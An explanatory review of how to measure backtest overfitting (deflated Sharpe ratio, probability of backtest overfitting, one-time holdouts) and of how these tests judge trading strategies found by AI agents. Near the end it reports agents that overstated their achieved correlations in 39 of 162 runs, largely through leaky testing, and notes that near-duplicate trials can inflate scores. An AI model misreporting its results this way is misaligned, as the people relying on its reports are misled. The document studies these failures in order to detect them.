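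In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models data from randomised experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to refine its analysis and could see the estimated effect after each round. When asked whether the effect was significant, the models reported a false positive 11.1% of the time, compared with 7.5% for their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results.

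The researchers' solution, Lock Before Reveal, divides the participants into batches. The agent commits to its analysis before it sees a batch's results, and can then use those results to improve the analysis of the next batch. Every participant counts towards the final estimate, whereas Guo's method discards any data that shaped the candidate. The false positive rate fell to 6.8%. The excess over 5% probably comes from the statistical approximation and not from the search, because the models' first analyses had a similar rate.

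### Software experiments at Netflix

Netflix uses anytime-valid tests to check software updates, as Michael Lindon of Netflix describes in a 2026 issue of *ERCIM News*. The company first sends an update to a small random group of devices and compares them continuously with devices running the old version. If performance drops, it cancels the release. With a conventional test, Netflix would either have to wait for a fixed amount of data while users put up with the fault, or check constantly and get false alarms. One experiment can track hundreds of related measurements, so Lindon recommends a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that uses e-values and allows for any dependence between them.

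Lindon then explains how an agent could take over when an update fails. The agent would form a hypothesis about which lines of code caused the problem, change them, run a new experiment and repeat until it had fixed the fault. Online FDR control would act as a "governance layer" that keeps false discoveries from steering later experiments. Lindon gives no error rates for agents working this way.

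Such a system would have to decide what counts as a new piece of evidence. One device can send many measurements in an evening, and a slow home connection affects all of them. Guo simulated this problem using groups of highly correlated observations with no real effect. Treating every observation as new evidence produced a false positive 73% of the time, while combining each group into one observation reduced this to 1.3%.

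## How is backtest overfitting measured?

Someone who backtests trading strategies has only one market history, and a useful amount of new data takes years to arrive. Financial researchers have therefore built measures that account for the search that produced a backtest. The minimum backtest length and the deflated Sharpe ratio compare the winning strategy with the best result that luck would produce in a search of the same size. The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often the winner on one part of the history does poorly on the rest.

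### The best Sharpe ratio that luck would produce

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its backtest will show a positive or negative one by chance. Over $y$ years, the backtested ratio has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, which is 1 for a one-year backtest and 0.45 for five years. Only a longer history reduces this standard deviation, so switching from monthly to daily returns does not help.

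For $N$ independent strategies with no skill, the expected highest annual Sharpe ratio is approximately

$$\frac{M_N}{\sqrt{y}},\qquad M_N=0.4228\,a_N+0.5772\,b_N.$$

Here $a_N$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed result exceeds with probability $1/N$. The second value, $b_N$, is the number it exceeds with a probability 2.718 times smaller (2.718 is Euler's number, $e$). The weight 0.5772 is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, and 0.4228 is one minus that constant. For 1,000 strategies the two values are 3.09 and 3.38, so

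$$M_{1000}=0.4228\times 3.09+0.5772\times 3.38\approx 3.26.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.46 for a five-year backtest, slightly above the exact figure of 1.45. If the strategies' returns have an annual volatility of 12%, the best of 1,000 useless ones should appear to beat its benchmark by about 17% a year. A simulation in *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code, found an average of 2.50 for the best of 100 strategies over one year, compared with 2.53 from the formula.

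Bailey and colleagues used the same formula to work out how much data a search needs. If an investor wants the expected best of $N$ useless strategies to stay at some Sharpe ratio $S$, solving for $y$ gives the minimum backtest length in years:

$$y_{\min}=\left(\frac{M_N}{S}\right)^2.$$

| Independent strategies tried | $M_N$ | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio over five years | Minimum backtest length for $S=1$ |
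|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 years |

The expected best result rises fastest over the first few dozen trials. It increases less between 1,000 and a million trials than between one and 45.

When someone tries 45 independent configurations on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio averages 1, but it exceeds 1 in only about 44% of such searches. Bailey and colleagues overstate this when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is almost guaranteed to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. Because the best result can exceed its average, a backtest that meets the minimum length can still owe its result to luck, and they describe the minimum as necessary but not sufficient.

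### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum backtest length assumes that returns follow a normal distribution and that the trials differ only by luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, drops both assumptions. It starts with a threshold, the best Sharpe ratio to expect from luck given how much the trials' results actually varied:

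$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\,M_N.$$

It then measures how far the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio, $SR$, lies above that threshold, relative to the uncertainty in $SR$:

$$DSR=Z\!\left[\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right].$$

$Z$ turns the number of standard deviations into a probability between 0 and 1. Users of the measure usually require at least 0.95. Besides $SR$, the calculation needs five inputs:

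- $N$ is the number of independent trials. More trials raise the threshold.
- $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials. A search that ranges over very different strategies gets more extreme results, so it faces a higher threshold.
- $T$ is the number of returns in the backtest, usually days. A longer record makes the Sharpe ratio more certain.
- $g_3$ is the skew of the returns. It is negative when rare large losses interrupt steady small gains. Such a strategy can look good because few of the losses happened to fall within the backtest, so negative skew lowers the score.
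- $g_4$ is the kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails are, meaning how often extreme returns occur. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and higher values lower the score.

López de Prado (2015), in *Advances in Quantitative Meta-Strategies*, works through an example in which an analyst picks a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 from 100 independent trials, whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The backtest covers 1,250 days (five years of 250 days), and the returns have a skew of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

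1. The formula uses daily figures, so $SR=2.5/\sqrt{250}=0.158$ and $\sqrt{V}=\sqrt{0.5/250}=0.0447$.
2. For 100 trials $M_N$ is 2.53, so $SR_0=0.0447\times 2.53=0.113$. That is an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.79.
3. The strategy exceeds the threshold by 0.0449 a day. Multiplying by $\sqrt{1249}$ gives 1.59.
4. The skew and kurtosis terms give $1+0.474+0.056=1.53$, and the square root is 1.24.
5. Dividing 1.59 by 1.24 gives 1.28, and $Z[1.28]=0.90$.

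The strategy fails, although its result would have been 4.5 standard errors above a threshold of zero if the analyst had tested no other candidates. A result that high happens by luck about three times in a million. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the example | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 46 trials | 0.95 |
| 1,000 trials | 0.64 |
| Variance of 0.2, which is what luck alone would give over five years | 0.99 |
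| 2,500 days | 0.97 |
| Normally distributed returns | 0.94 |

López de Prado and the blog post both describe the result as a 90% probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero. This is a common misreading of the p-value. The deflated Sharpe ratio is roughly one minus a p-value, so it describes how unusual the result would be if luck had produced it. The probability that the strategy works also depends on how many of the strategies in the search had any skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, a later paper by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors in using the Sharpe ratio.

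The requirement of 0.95 is also much stricter than a 5% error rate. Suppose 100 useless strategies have normally distributed returns and differ only by luck. The best is expected to be 2.53 standard errors above zero, and to score 0.95 it must be another 1.64 above that, or about 4.2 in total. The best of 100 reaches 4.2 in about 0.15% of searches. A test that allowed a 5% error rate, as the Reality Check does, would set the threshold near 3.3. The formula's threshold is higher because it adds the full uncertainty of a single strategy, although the best of 100 varies much less from search to search. Many real effects will therefore fail the test.

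The formula has no term for volatility clustering, the tendency of days with large price moves to follow each other. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (2026), López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues derive a standard error for the Sharpe ratio that accounts for this clustering.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio judges one strategy against a formula. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, judge the act of choosing: does picking the best strategy on past data lead to a good strategy on other data? The procedure has five steps:

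1. Line up the daily profits and losses of every trial, one column per trial, over the same days.
2. Cut the history into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that winner among all the trials on the other half.
5. Repeat for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the strategy that performs best on one half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. Bailey and colleagues recommend dividing the data into 16 blocks for most cases, which gives 12,870 ways to choose the eight blocks used for selection. Each block stays intact, so the method preserves patterns within a month or a quarter.

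A small example with four strategies and four one-year blocks shows how the calculation works. For simplicity, it uses total returns in percent instead of Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | −5 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 1 | −4 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

An ordinary backtest would report strategy A. There are six ways to choose two years out of four.

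| Years used to choose | Winner | Winner's return in those years | Its return in the other years | Its rank there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 16 | −4 | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | B | 6 | 5 | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 10 | 2 | 3rd |
| 2 and 3 | C | 8 | 0 | 4th |
| 2 and 4 | A | 8 | 4 | 3rd |
| 3 and 4 | D | 10 | −3 | 4th |

The winner lands in the bottom half in five of six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 83%. An investor would have done better picking a strategy at random than picking the past winner.

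If every strategy is useless, the winner on one half of the data is equally likely to rank above or below the median on the other, so the probability of backtest overfitting averages 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 5%. They tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test of that version alone put the probability that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero at less than 1%. The probability of backtest overfitting was 55%. They then added a real effect to the first five trading days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The probability of overfitting separated the two cases far better than the Sharpe ratios did, although a 5% limit would also have rejected the strategy based on the real effect.

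The 12,870 splits make the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate a margin of error below one percentage point, but their calculation treats the splits as independent even though they all reuse the same few years of data.

The measure can also mislead even when it is estimated precisely. If all the trials are about equally good, the winner will often fall below the median, so the score will be poor even if every strategy would make money. Adding hopeless strategies lowers the median and makes the winner look more reliable. Using the measure to guide a search would overfit the measure itself.

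Bailey and colleagues also say that when a search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, only its final outcome should count as a trial. An AI agent that builds each strategy on the last would therefore produce only one trial per session, with nothing to rank it against. The analyst would need many independent sessions, and the measure would then assess overfitting from choosing among sessions but not the overfitting within each one.

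### Trials that overlap

The formula for $M_N$ assumes independent trials, but the 8,800 versions of the monthly rule overlapped heavily. The formula predicts a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent strategies over four years. The best ratio observed was 1.27, which is what it predicts for about 100 independent strategies. The estimate of 100 is rough because it comes from one random dataset, but counting all 8,800 versions as independent would clearly make the threshold too high.

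The usual reply is to estimate an effective number of trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns explain most of the variation among the trials. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, uses a formula based on the correlations between the $K$ trials:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K^2}{\text{sum of all squared correlations}}.$$

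The sum runs over the full table of correlations, including each trial's correlation of 1 with itself. If no trials are correlated, the sum is $K$ and the effective number is $K$. If all are identical, the sum is $K^2$ and the effective number is 1.

Such estimates can be too lenient. If every pair among 1,000 useless strategies has a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an effective number of about 4 independent strategies, and the best of four independent strategies averages 1.0 standard error above zero. But the best of these 1,000 averages 2.3 standard errors above zero, about the same as the best of 55 independent strategies. Nikolopoulos notes that the formula does not describe the maximum for every pattern of correlation. It suits searches made up of many separate families of similar strategies, but applying it to a single family would set the bar far too low.

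Overlap also distorts $V$, the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios. Suppose the analyst in López de Prado's example adds 900 near-copies of an average strategy to the 100 trials. The number of trials rises to 1,000, but $V$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The annual threshold drops from 1.79 to 0.73, and the deflated Sharpe ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.999. An agent that makes hundreds of tiny changes to one idea could do this unintentionally. The analyst should group similar trials before counting them or calculating $V$. The Reality Check avoids the problem because it uses neither the number of trials nor $V$.

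### When nobody knows the number of trials

Nikolopoulos raises the more basic objection that corrections for data snooping assume the researcher knows how many candidates the search covered. In modern machine learning, that number is often implicit or effectively infinite, because the search adapts as it goes.

When an agent runs the search, a log of every trial helps measure overfitting. *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system that sends every strategy an agent proposes through one evaluation program, which logs it and uses the number of trials to compute the deflated Sharpe ratio. Without such a log, an outsider can instead calculate how many trials could have been run with the result still statistically significant. In López de Prado's example the limit is 46 trials, which an agent left running overnight would probably exceed.

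Nikolopoulos proposes auditing the whole workflow on data known to contain no signal, which avoids the need to count trials. The researcher generates artificial prices with features that lead models to overfit, such as volatility clustering and fat tails, but with no way to predict the next return. The researcher then runs the workflow on these prices, including data preparation, tuning, selection and trading rules, and evaluates it by walk-forward testing: choosing a strategy on earlier data and scoring it on the period that follows. Repeating this many times shows how well the selected strategy does when there is nothing to find. If the workflow regularly produces significant results, it is faulty and its results on real prices are not evidence.

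Some of the artificial datasets contain a decoy. For example, recorded prices can bounce between the buying and selling price, which creates a predictable pattern that nobody can trade on profitably. A workflow that shows a backtest profit from the bounce fails the audit because traders could not earn that profit, even though the pattern is in the data.

In volatility forecasting, Nikolopoulos shows that testing on randomly chosen days improves reported accuracy even when there is no signal, because the model trains on days that come after the ones it predicts. As with omitted trading costs, adjusting for the number of trials does not correct this error. Gencay planted a strategy that could see future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting tests.

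A workflow that passes the audit can still pick a lucky strategy, so Nikolopoulos also measures the gap between the winning strategy's score in the search and its walk-forward score. Artificial data also can't expose flaws in the real dataset, such as a share list that omits companies that went bankrupt.

### Do the scores predict later performance?

These measures are useful only if strategies that score well go on to perform better, and the evidence for that is weak. MinervaScore, built in 2026, combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting, Hansen's test and a minimum track record length into one grade. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the score's developers calibrated it on 359,062 backtests and then ran a pre-registered test against real market performance. The rank correlation between grade and later result was 0.013 (p =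 0.40). If the test was two-sided, those figures imply about 4,000 strategies, enough to make a true correlation much above 0.04 unlikely. The developers describe the score as a layer for validation and reporting and do not claim that it predicts returns.

Older evidence comes from Quantopian, a website where amateurs wrote and backtested trading algorithms. Wiecki and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their later performance. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and algorithms that users had backtested more often tended to fall further short of their backtests. The second result supports the theory behind the deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of trials, but it does not show that deflating the ratio would have identified the good algorithms.

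One reply is that the measures are meant to reject lucky strategies rather than to rank the survivors. If almost every strategy is useless, no score can rank them by future return. Real effects also fade. Zheng cites a study of 97 published predictors of share returns, whose returns were 26% lower in later data not used in the original studies and 58% lower after publication. A strategy's effect can therefore be real when an analyst tests it but shrink by the time an investor adopts it, and no measure based on past data can predict that.

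### Acceptance rules tested on planted signals

Researchers rarely know which real strategies have skill, so it is hard to tell whether a set of acceptance rules works or merely rejects many strategies. Zheng estimates that a direct comparison on real portfolios would need about 37 years of data. The alternative is to simulate searches in which some strategies are given a real advantage. Each simulated search had 40 candidate strategies, five of them with a real advantage, and 322 days of data on which to choose. A candidate had to pass four rules: a positive average return in at least three of four sub-periods, a positive average after removing its five best days, a minimum sample size, and a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. The search accepted the passing candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio, or nothing if none passed.

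Zheng compared this with an ordinary search, which always accepts the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio, and with random acceptance, which accepts that same candidate on a weighted coin flip. The coin is weighted so that random acceptance accepts as often as the rules do. If the rules lead to no fewer mistakes than the coin flip, any advantage they have over the ordinary search comes only from accepting less often.

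Each row of the table covers 400 simulated searches. The t-statistic is the real signals' average advantage across the 322 days, measured in standard errors. The overlapping candidates are strategies in the same market, with a correlation of about 0.89.

| Candidates | t-statistic of real signals | Ordinary search: share of picks that were false | Rules: share of searches that accepted anything | Rules: share of accepted that were false |
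|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| Independent | 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Independent | 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Overlapping | 1.00 | 39% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Overlapping | 1.51 | 19% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Overlapping | 2.51 | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| Overlapping | 4.00 | 0.3% | 98% | 0% |

Zheng states in the abstract that the rules eliminate false discoveries when signals are weak, but 40% of the discoveries they accepted were false when signals were weakest. Zheng still counts that case as a success because every pick accepted at random was false. The rules accepted results from 1.7% of the 400 searches, or about seven, so the 40% comes from about three mistakes. Random acceptance uses the ordinary search's picks unchanged, so over many searches its false share should match the ordinary search's 59%. Seven picks at that rate would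 include three or fewer mistakes about 30% of the time, so this result gives no real evidence that the rules do better than random acceptance.

The evidence is better for slightly stronger signals. With a t-statistic of 1.44, the rules accepted something in about 19 searches and made no mistakes, whereas random acceptance would average four or five. However, they accepted nothing in 95% of searches, even though every search contained five real signals.

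Zheng finds that the rules do more harm than good when the t-statistic is above about 2.5. With overlapping candidates and a t-statistic of 2.51, the ordinary search was wrong 2% of the time, and the rules avoided those mistakes by passing up 61% of the searches. But this threshold depends on the number of candidates. The best of 35 useless candidates averages about 2.1 standard errors above zero, while the best of 1,000 would average 3.2 and would usually beat a single real signal with a t-statistic of 2.87. Zheng tested searches with only 20 to 80 candidates, and an agent that tries thousands would need the rules for much stronger signals.

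Zheng's most practical finding was that the rules work far better after subtracting the market's return from each strategy's return. At first, Zheng mistakenly applied them to absolute returns. The deflated Sharpe ratio then rejected every real signal at every strength, and the other rules rejected many of them. In the realistic data, the market's daily swings were about three times as large as the variation specific to each strategy, which cut a t-statistic of 4 to about 1.3. After Zheng subtracted the market return, the rules accepted a real signal with a t-statistic of 4 in 98% of searches.

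Nothing in the output pointed to an error. It looked like a search that had found no good strategies, which is what a careful analyst expects most of the time. Zheng recommends that anyone setting up such rules plant known signals in the data and report how often each rule rejects those signals and how often it rejects noise.

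## What survives when AI agents search for trading strategies?

Corrections for data snooping have rejected almost every trading strategy that AI agents have found in real market data. The most detailed evidence comes from two independent researchers, Eray Gencay and Henry Zhang. In 2026 both published search systems that log every trial and keep the final data away from the agent, and both report failures as well as successes. So few strategies passed that either most of the agents' finds were due to chance, or the tests also rejected strategies that work.

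### Strategies built from approved parts

The agent in Gencay's system builds each strategy by calling tools rather than writing code. The tools let it add approved features, such as a share's return over the past year, combine them into a signal, and choose how to turn the signal into a portfolio. The system checks every call and returns an error if the call uses anything not on the approved list, so the agent can correct it. With these checks, 99 of 100 proposals were valid, while all 60 proposals in a comparison run without them had invalid names or settings. No approved feature uses future prices, so the agent cannot look ahead through its tools.

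Gencay had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose 100 strategies for trading shares of large American companies. The agent was given results for 2017–2021, the design data, but not for 2022–2025. The final trial ledger held 102 entries. The best strategy picked shares once a month based on recent price swings and unusual trading volume, betting against the recent trend. The table compares it with two passive benchmarks, each of which counts as one trial because nobody searched for it.

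| | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Total return, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best strategy | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 4.7% |
| Equal amounts of all the shares | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5% |

The agent comfortably beat the market on the design data. But across 102 trials, luck alone would be expected to produce a best Sharpe ratio of 1.21, and the strategy's deflated score was 0.86, below the required 0.95. It would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to pass. The estimated probability of backtest overfitting was only 1% because most of the other candidates lost money, so it did not reveal the problem.

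A second search, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, tried 39 combinations of features, compared with 22 in the GPT-4.1 search. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 on the design data and −0.33 afterwards.

Gencay then ran five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, each with 18 trials. All five ended with a strategy that trades on breakouts in volatility. These strategies returned between 26% and 33% on the later data, less than holding all the shares would have earned. Their deflated scores were only 0.15 to 0.29, so none passed. The agreement between the runs adds little evidence, since three of the five strategies were nearly identical.

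To check that the procedure could accept anything, Gencay tested it on 39 funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with nine years of held-out data. Two passive benchmarks passed, the S&P 500 fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.53) and an equal mix of the funds with 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). The Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23. Gencay's own trading system, which had made 34% on gold in 2007–2016, lost 13% over the next nine years, while gold itself returned 257%. A portfolio with random weights gained 23%, which is a reason to distrust any profit on later data taken alone. The two passes show that the test can detect the return from owning assets through a long boom, but not that it can detect skill.

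A follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gencay, 2026), moved the correction into the search itself. A strategy counts as a discovery only if it beats a threshold based on the trials so far. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The one discovery had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54, so it remains unconfirmed. Some searches also stopped once the threshold had matched or exceeded the best result for three trials in a row. They ended after eight or nine trials and cost about 10 cents each instead of $1.80. Because the search can influence a threshold inside the loop, Gencay added safeguards against the threshold falling.

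### Eleven years of new data

Four years of held-out data are too few to confirm most good strategies. A strategy's t-statistic is approximately

$$t = SR\sqrt{y},$$

where $SR$ is its annual Sharpe ratio and $y$ the number of years. The usual threshold is about 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, close to that of the stock market, therefore needs $(2/0.6)^2\approx 11$ years of new data. Even then it has only an even chance of passing, because the measured ratio falls below the true one half of the time.

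| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance | Chance of passing with four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 87 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 52% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 98% |

The correction for the search comes on top of this. After Gencay's 102 trials, a strategy had to show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 over five years of design data. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would do that about once in 800 attempts. The bar is much higher with more trials and less data. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the ledger held 545 trials and the test period lasted 139 days. The best of that many trials would be expected to reach a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 a year, by luck alone, and no strategy came near it.

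A strategy that makes thousands of separate bets a day can gather enough evidence in months. A researcher who commits to one hypothesis before seeing any results faces almost no deflation for multiple testing, but still needs years of market data.

### A holdout that opens once

Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, built a system on the principle that the language model proposes and only fixed code decides. It works mainly on options, in these steps:

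1. Before the first trial, the system freezes the data split, the assumed trading costs, the number of trials and the acceptance rules. Changing any of them starts a new search.
2. The model fills in a short form with a hypothesis and a rationale. Fixed code turns the hypothesis into a trade and tests it on the discovery data.
3. The system refuses duplicates and near-duplicates, such as an old idea with one number changed. A budget of 50 trials therefore buys 50 distinct ideas.
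4. A proposal has to pass every rule. It must make money after costs and at higher costs, include enough trades, and keep a positive lower bound when the system resamples its weekly profits. A high score on one rule cannot make up for failing another.
5. At most three proposals go on to the validation data. A survivor can then face the final holdout, which opens once. The system records the opening before it reads the data, so even a crash uses up the holdout.

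Each ledger entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting a failure breaks the chain. Some of Zhang's roughly two dozen campaigns ran on earlier versions of the system that had the same stages.

In one campaign, the model proposed a trading rule for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. On Mondays and Tuesdays, if the price was high enough, the rule was to sell insurance against a fall in the fund that same day. The insurance had a fixed maximum payout, and this table gives profits in units of that payout.

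| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 – August 2025 | August 2025 – February 2026 | February – August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit per trade | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

One trading rule had a Sharpe ratio of 3 on validation data, high enough to persuade most investors. On the holdout, it made a little money and passed eight of nine tests, but it lost money in one half of the period, so the system rejected it.

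Zhang calls this the clearest example of the system working, and it probably is, though half a year is a short test. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months is about 1.4, so a strategy with a true ratio of 2 would score 0.26 or lower about 11% of the time. Because the holdout can be used only once, such a strategy could not be retested on that data.

Two results passed. Shares that traded more heavily off public exchanges did worse over the following days and weeks in every year from 2021 to 2026. The t-statistics ranged from −3.1 to −5.8, and the weakest has a p-value near 0.002, which stays just under 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for two dozen campaigns. In the second result, shares that fell hardest on days of a market-wide crash tended to recover. Zhang had predicted before that campaign that large moves would continue, so this result needs testing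 on fresh data more than the off-exchange result does. Zhang presents both as research findings, not trading strategies.

The acceptance rules also let several errors through at first:

- A bet on the S&P 500 rising overnight passed validation with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit came from the market's general rise. Zhang now subtracts the market's move for this type of trade.
- In a test of 232 simple rules, four passed discovery. Some bought after a fall over 20 days and others after a rise, so the direction of the move told them nothing. Buying anything would have worked in that period.
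- Among 138 hypotheses about a prediction market, the only one to pass used trading volume from the same period it was predicting.
- Zhang spent one holdout before measuring the trading costs that the strategy depended on.

Zhang added a rule after each of these errors. The rules may need more repairs, since they have already needed this many and one person noticed all of the errors.

### Why leakage is a different problem

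The error in data snooping comes from choosing the highest of many correct scores, whereas leakage makes the scores wrong. Even a single trial can mislead when there is leakage, and no adjustment for the number of trials can correct the error. Held-out data do not help if they contain the same leak. Gencay's planted strategy passed the statistical corrections because it used each share's return a day early, and it did even better on the held-out data, with a Sharpe ratio of 51.5.

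A ratio of 51.5 is too high to be credible, but most leaks are smaller. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when the backtest used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening. The whole profit came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, because the backtest had let the rule trade at a price set before the news.

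Wang checks whether future data leaked to an agent by replaying its recorded decisions on a copy of the market in which everything after a certain day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, future data has leaked. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It caught 36 when the random data began at fixed points in the year, and all 48 when the random data began on days when the agent made a decision.

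Language models can also leak information into a backtest, because their training data may cover the markets they are supposed to predict. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, against 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that checks on a backtest's inputs cannot catch this leak, because the information is in the model's weights. Gencay's list of approved parts doesn't prevent it either. GPT-4.1's training data run into 2024, so the model could have favoured parts because its training data showed them doing well in the supposedly unseen years. If it did, that still wasn't enough for any strategy to pass.

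Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work, and hiding names works only partly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes models that worked out masked company names and dates from small clues. It also cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after their training data ended. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such a drop cannot prove memorisation, because the market changed too.

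Memory can change what an agent does without making it better. When the benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) gave an agent no market data at all, the agent traded if it saw real company codes, losing a little money, and stayed in cash if the codes were disguised. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs with and without real names. Agents that saw the names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because they held more shares. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with names than without.

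In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) disguised the data more thoroughly. Their company, Everesteer, runs a platform where agents build prediction models from futures prices without seeing the dates or the names of the contracts. No agent beat the platform's own benchmark model. Claude Opus 5.5 agents came closest in the main experiments, with an average return of 20.2% in virtual money against the benchmark's 28.2%.

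Disguise did not stop the agents from creating leaks themselves. In 39 of 162 runs, the agent claimed a correlation with future returns more than 0.2 above the one it achieved, a large gap given that a good run achieved about 0.12. Most of these agents had tested their models on randomly chosen days. The models predicted returns over the next 20 days, so the return period for a test day mostly overlapped with those of the training days on either side. In 26 of the 28 runs that tested on random days, the agent overstated its correlation by more than 0.2. Agents that tested on a later period almost always reported their results accurately.

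### How often published papers correct for the search

Most research on AI trading agents gives readers little of this protection. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and the predictions beforehand, and language models then coded each paper with supporting quotations.

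Only seven of the 75 papers (9%) reported a result adjusted for the number of trials. Another 23 gave a count of trials, but in 13 of those the count covered only repeats of one set-up with different random seeds. Repeats show how much results vary between runs, but not how many set-ups the researchers tried first. Xu and colleagues describe a well-known agent, FinMem, whose developers chose its risk setting by the highest return in the test period and also reported five repeated trials. Xu and colleagues also reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected for multiple trials.

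The audit also found that 51% of the papers deducted no trading costs. In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training data ended, and 50 of those did not control for what the model might remember. Five papers deducted trading costs, controlled for leakage and counted trials.

The typical test lasted 12 months, and the 13 papers that put a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion had a median of 2.0. The best of about 25 useless strategies tested over one year would also have a ratio of 2.0 on average. Too few papers stated a ratio to show whether shorter tests produce higher ones. Three of Zhang's five predictions failed, including one that even fewer papers would report their trials. Zhang selected the collection that the 91 papers came from and sells research tools in this field, but the codes and quotations are public.

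### Is there nothing to find?

Weak tests, narrow searches and efficient markets could each cause AI agents' trading strategies to be rejected, and there is some evidence for all three. The rejections are therefore not enough to conclude that agents cannot find strategies that work.

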